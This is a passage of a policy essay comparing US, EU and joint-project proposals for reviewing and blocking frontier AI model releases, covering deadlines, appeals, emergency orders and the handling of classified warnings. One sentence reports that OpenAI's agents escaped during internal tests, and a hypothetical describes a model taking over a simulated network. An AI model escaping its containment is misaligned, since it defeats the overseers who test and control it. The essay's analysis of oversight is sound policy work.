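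The 737 MAX also shows that a right to decide is worth little unless the maker has a duty to report bad test results and later changes. This applies even more to AI, because a developer may produce several new versions in the time the FAA spends on one design. The duty also has to cover employees' unresolved concerns, because Boeing's staff had identified the fault and kept it inside the company.

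Reasons, deadlines and appeals take little effort to provide, and the cryptographers' experience suggests that they matter most when the reviewer holds secrets. The secrecy order imposed on Davida came with none of these and was withdrawn after protests, while the NSA settled its two objections under a system that offered explanations and an outside committee. Two cases are not much evidence, but the government could feasibly offer the same terms for AI because it would have only a few developers to deal with.

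Review also has to come early enough to change the outcome. By the time the NSABB saw the bird flu papers, the viruses already existed and the journals were waiting to publish. Officials who first see a model 30 days before the developer's partners receive it are in much the same position.

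## Competing proposals for who should decide

Several members of Congress want to replace voluntary review with a statute. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, called Order 14409 a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Representative Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Two months later, five Democratic senators complained that officials were judging models unpredictably and by unclear standards (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

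Most proposals would have someone outside the company test or audit the strongest models. They differ over who should do the testing, whether anyone can stop a release, and what happens if the testers have not finished on time.

### NSA review with recommendations that bind

On 10 November 2026 Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules, in coordination with the Department of Defense, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing it or deploying it after a substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological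 or radiological weapons.

The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, so the NSA would have something close to a veto. If the NSA recommends a filter that stops 99.9% of dangerous requests, and the best one the developer can build stops 99%, the model stays off the market without a formal ban. But if the government fails to finish its review in time, the developer may deploy the model.

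Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has classified information and hacking experience, and under his bill a developer could not avoid its questions by declining to take part. When he announced the bill in September, he said it was not "about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

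The main difficulty with having the NSA review frontier models is that it exploits software flaws and wants to use the models itself. A developer that suspects the agency's motives can legally refuse a voluntary review, but not a mandatory one. The NSA also has no special knowledge of pathogens, so it would have to borrow experts for the biological half of the review.

Supporters can answer that the Commerce Department would write the rules, which partly addresses the Federation of American Scientists' complaint that one official both sets and applies the standard under the present order. The deadline also limits how long the NSA can delay a model by not acting. It offers less protection against a recommendation the NSA issues, because MeriTalk's account mentions no expiry date or appeal process for recommendations.

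### Mandatory civilian testing without a veto

OpenAI proposed a federal framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed in June 2026. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain what it had done about them. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, and CAISI would not have to retest a model after every minor update.

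This design gives no official the power to hold back a company's product for political reasons, the abuse Conner fears. It still puts pressure on the developer, because a hospital group that learned CAISI had advised stronger safeguards could refuse to buy the model until they were added. OpenAI would also keep developers liable for severe harm, and a company that had ignored a published warning would have a weak defense in court.

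Fatima Faisal Khan, who wrote the institute's review, considers this combination workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. She also objects to letting the developer launch if CAISI misses its deadline, because this makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI could run two evaluations at once and each took a month, it could handle 24 a year, enough for five developers that each launch four models. But if all five launched a model in the same month to keep up with one another, three models would be released untested.

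OpenAI's phased start would not prevent such a rush. Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. She also questions OpenAI's plan for a new industry of certified private assessors, since the government could examine about five developers itself.

She also worries about the order of events. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place. Congress could override them in a day, but there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and the framework doesn't define "severe risk". If Congress overrode the state laws first, the country could spend years with neither set of rules working.

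### Tiered vetting

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, proposes that either CAISI or licensed private firms vet every frontier model for safety before its release. A model that failed would stay off the market, but any decision to block it would be temporary and as reversible as possible. The evaluators would consult the intelligence agencies, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before the public.

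Tiers are attractive because they reduce the harm a mistake does. If evaluators cannot decide whether a model is dangerous, power companies and hospitals can use it to repair their systems while the tests continue. An overcautious decision then deprives the public of a product for some weeks, but defenders still have their best tool, which the June export order took from them.

Third Way concedes that agencies can be slow, noting that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. It also accepts that a president could use a formal blocking power for reasons unrelated to safety. But it argues that the White House already decides which models reach the market, through executive orders and export directives, so a statute would constrain an existing power.

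That answer is only partly convincing. The June order rested on disputed law, which gave developers some protection. A clear statutory power would be much harder to challenge, so a badly drafted statute could leave developers worse off. Third Way does not say how many days a review should last, what should happen when that time runs out, or who should hear an appeal. Those details would largely determine how easily a president could abuse the power.

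### Disclosure, audits and emergency orders

Other proposals let developers decide on ordinary releases but try to make their conduct visible. State laws in California and New York already work this way. OpenAI cites these laws and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of an emerging consensus, which it says Congress should adopt nationally.

On 4 June, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and review them yearly. Developers would normally have 15 days to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. ArentFox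 Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* notes that the transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call.

In July the same two members introduced a narrower and tougher bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Each year an auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. For the very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed "independent verification organisation" would also judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months, and its assessments would cover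 the company's internal use of models as well as public releases.

If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then act in two stages to restrict the model's development, internal use or release. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

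1. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The Secretary would first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

2. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. The developer could challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

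Every order would have to state what would end it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. Lutnick's letters in June met neither requirement. But until the final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 was short enough to fall within a single provisional order, so Anthropic could still have lost its product for that time without a judge considering the evidence.

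The bill's technical safeguards also have a gap. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant methods he had published, but if he had published none, he could make the finding without a technical assessment.

The best reason for this approach is that it follows a company's work continuously. A review tied to public launches would have missed the escape of OpenAI's agents during internal tests in July. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action defended the June draft's use of private verifiers, saying it would be riskier not to rely on them. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen replied that without federal staff to enforce the rules, "it's just words on paper".

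Third Way's more basic criticism is that neither the draft nor the bill requires anyone to decide before a launch whether to block the model. The companies would also pay the firms that inspect them, as Boeing paid the employees who acted for the FAA. The FRONTIER Act addresses this conflict of interest by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. However, the bill would shield verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier could lose its licence but would not have to pay damages for a catastrophe.

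The FRONTIER Act would allow officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. This rule is meant to end improvised orders, but a future Secretary could instead cite the threat from foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, and argue that the rule did not apply.

The bill gives the intelligence agencies no formal part in an emergency order, because the Commerce Secretary would have to consult only his own under secretary for AI security. The rival AI Kill Switch Act, described in the Office of Representative Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the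 Director of National Intelligence. A draft from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would instead bring different kinds of knowledge together on a board. The heads of the NSA, CISA and other bodies would choose some members, and others would be technical experts with no ties to AI developers.

### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to release the model.

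The Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand information and evaluate models. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

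Under the EU AI Act, a developer can read its obligations in advance, and the AI Office, which enforces them, does not spy or exploit software flaws. But the Act leaves national security to the member states and does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office has no intelligence service of its own and no right to see what French or German agencies know, so it could conclude that a model was acceptable while a French agency had evidence of a planned attack.

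The exclusion does not cover a model on general sale, even if spies might misuse it, and the Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks. Member states may also pass on a warning, but it is uncertain whether they would, because an agency that shares a secret with a body serving 27 countries has to trust many more people than one that shares it at home.

### A joint public-private project

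Governments could build frontier models jointly with private developers instead of regulating those companies. Haydn Belfield (2025) explores this option in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. Under the public-private partnership, the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs with industry. He argues that such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one led by a large company or a single state.

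It would remove much of the division between the people who hold secrets and those with technical skill. Engineers and cleared officials would work in one organisation, so the officials would not have to wait until 30 days before release to see a model. They could also influence whether to train it, a decision that developers now make alone. Allied governments would take part in decisions too, whereas in June Washington and Anthropic negotiated over allied access without them.

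A frontier AI project that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars of public money would have as much reason to find its own models safe as the Atomic Energy Commission had to find reactors safe, and nobody outside the project could block its decisions. The project might also give a few governments exclusive control over a powerful technology.

Belfield would partly address this by combining the project with domestic regulation and an international agency to monitor it. Allied members could also check an American president who wanted to misuse the models, if the agreement gave them real votes. But if Washington supplied most of the money, chips and secrets, it would probably have most of the real authority too. The government would also have to persuade private developers to join or find a lawful way to compel them.

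### The designs side by side

The proposals differ in who examines a model and who makes the final decision. For the joint project, the entries are based on an assumed board of officials, allies and companies.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides on release | What triggers review |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | In effect the NSA, through its recommendations | First release of a covered model, or a substantial change |
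| OpenAI's framework | CAISI | Developer | Release of one of the most capable models |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed verifiers | The vetting body | Planned release of a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an order | Regular reports, incidents and new risks |
| EU AI Act | Developer, and the AI Office where needed | Developer, unless the Commission restricts the model | 10²⁵ operations, then specific concerns |
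| Joint project | Its own staff | Its board | Plans for a training run or release |

They also differ in how a disagreement ends and who can learn what it was about.

| Proposal | When time runs out | Who hears an appeal | Who sees the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Developer may release after an unfinished review | Nobody, in MeriTalk's account | Developer receives the recommendations |
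| OpenAI's framework | Developer may release | Not needed, since CAISI cannot block | The public, through the developer |
| Third Way | Not specified | Not specified | The public, as far as practicable |
| FRONTIER Act | Order lapses after 45 or 90 days | A Commerce hearing, then a federal court | Developer and Congress; the public for final orders, with redactions |
| EU AI Act | No waiting period before release | EU courts | Developer |
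| Joint project | Board sets its own timetable | Depends on the agreement | Participating governments and companies |

### Day 30

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to launch a model that took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts. A single source, whom the government cannot reveal, has told an intelligence agency that a foreign intelligence service plans to use the model to poison a city's water supply once it is public. The developer says that real water systems have alarms and manual controls that the simulation lacked, and that models already on sale are nearly as capable. The government received the model 30 days ago, and the two sides still disagree.

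| Proposal | Who prevails on day 30 | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, by making recommendations or taking 30 more days | Wrongful delay |
| OpenAI's framework | Developer | Wrongful release |
| Third Way | The vetting body, which could admit only defenders for now | Wrongful delay for the public |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, unless the agency persuades the Commerce Secretary | Wrongful release without an order; wrongful delay during one |
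| EU AI Act | Developer, though a recall could follow | Wrongful release |
| Joint project | Whoever controls the board | Wrongful delay if officials do; wrongful release if the project needs results |

The NSA could lose its advantage under the American AI Security Act on day 60, because the developer could launch if the agency had not finished its review. An agency with doubtful evidence would therefore have a reason to issue a strict recommendation in the last week instead of admitting it was unsure.

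OpenAI's framework relies on publicity to restrain the developer, but publicity fails in this case. CAISI could publish the three successes in ten, but not the report about the water supply. Customers would see a middling test result and the developer's reassuring reply. The more important the information the government kept secret, the less the public findings would reflect the real danger.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the threatened attack could meet the definition of a catastrophe, so the Secretary could issue a provisional order. If the developer requested a hearing, the Secretary would have to give the developer all the information he had relied on. The bill does not exempt classified material from this requirement, although it allows redactions in published orders and a classified annex for Congress. The developer would get more than the court in *Ralls* thought a company was entitled to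 see. The Secretary might have to expose the source, rely on the test results alone or let the order lapse. If the warning concerned spying on diplomats instead of poisoned water, he probably could not issue an order, since nobody would be hurt and the property damage would be small.

In Europe, the launch would go ahead unless the Commission had already acted. A national agency could alert the AI Office, which could ask for evidence, test the model and seek a restriction. That could protect people if the foreign service needed months to prepare an attack, but not if the attack came in the first week or the developer had published the weights.

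Third Way's tiers offer the most useful middle option. Water companies could use the model to look for weaknesses while the evaluators tested the developer's claim about alarms and manual controls. This works only if the trusted users keep the model secure and can make repairs in time.

Which error is worse depends partly on how often warnings are right. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a delay does 1 unit of harm and an attack does 20, and that a delay prevents the attack whenever the warning is right. If one warning in ten is right, ignoring them all does an average of 2 units of harm per warning, and acting on them all does 1. If only one in 40 is right, ignoring them does 0.5, so delaying is the more harmful policy. The two policies do equal harm when one warning in 20 is right.

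To choose sensibly between releasing models by default and delaying them by default, Congress needs some idea of how often the agencies' warnings are right. An inspector with a clearance might be able to find out from the agencies' classified records. The inspector could review warnings after a few years and report the share that later evidence confirmed, without naming sources. The figure would be imperfect, because a warning might look like a false alarm if the delay it led to prevented the harm.

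### The Super Intelligence Force and the new Congress

None of these American proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Meanwhile, the administration's Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is due to report after 120 days, or about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement on 4 October.

Whatever its charter says, the task force cannot order a developer to hold back a model unless a department already has statutory power to do so. It would be useful for getting the NSA, CAISI and the Commerce Department to share what they know and agree on a decision. But it would not provide deadlines, appeals or published reasons unless the White House added them, and a later president could abolish it.

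The November elections improved the prospects for legislation without making it likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes even if united. Overriding a veto with every member voting would require up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

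Several of the bills have a Republican sponsor. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties, including Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

The FRONTIER Act may be losing bipartisan support. Trahan is reworking it, according to Politico reporting that Lau and colleagues cite, and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build new AI. The original would override state disclosure and audit rules, whether weaker or stronger, with no expiry date. Many Republicans want federal legislation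 mainly to avoid a patchwork of state laws, so the narrower override makes the bill more attractive to Democrats but removes much of Republicans' reason to vote for it.

The bills will also lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would reduce their own influence. The choice of committee could affect what the bills contain. House leaders sent the American AI Security Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Members who oversee the Commerce Department may prefer to strengthen CAISI, while those who oversee the NSA may trust that agency's judgement more.

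Congress may decide sooner who controls chip exports. After the scandal over Megaspeed and Nvidia, members of both parties tried to add new restrictions to the annual defence bill, with support from both parties' leaders in the House. A revised version of one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Congress would thus make the decision itself, removing the discretion the Commerce Department used to approve the H200 sales.

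States could regulate frontier models before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships. Unless Congress preempts state laws first, any of those states could pass a law that lets its own regulator block a model's release.
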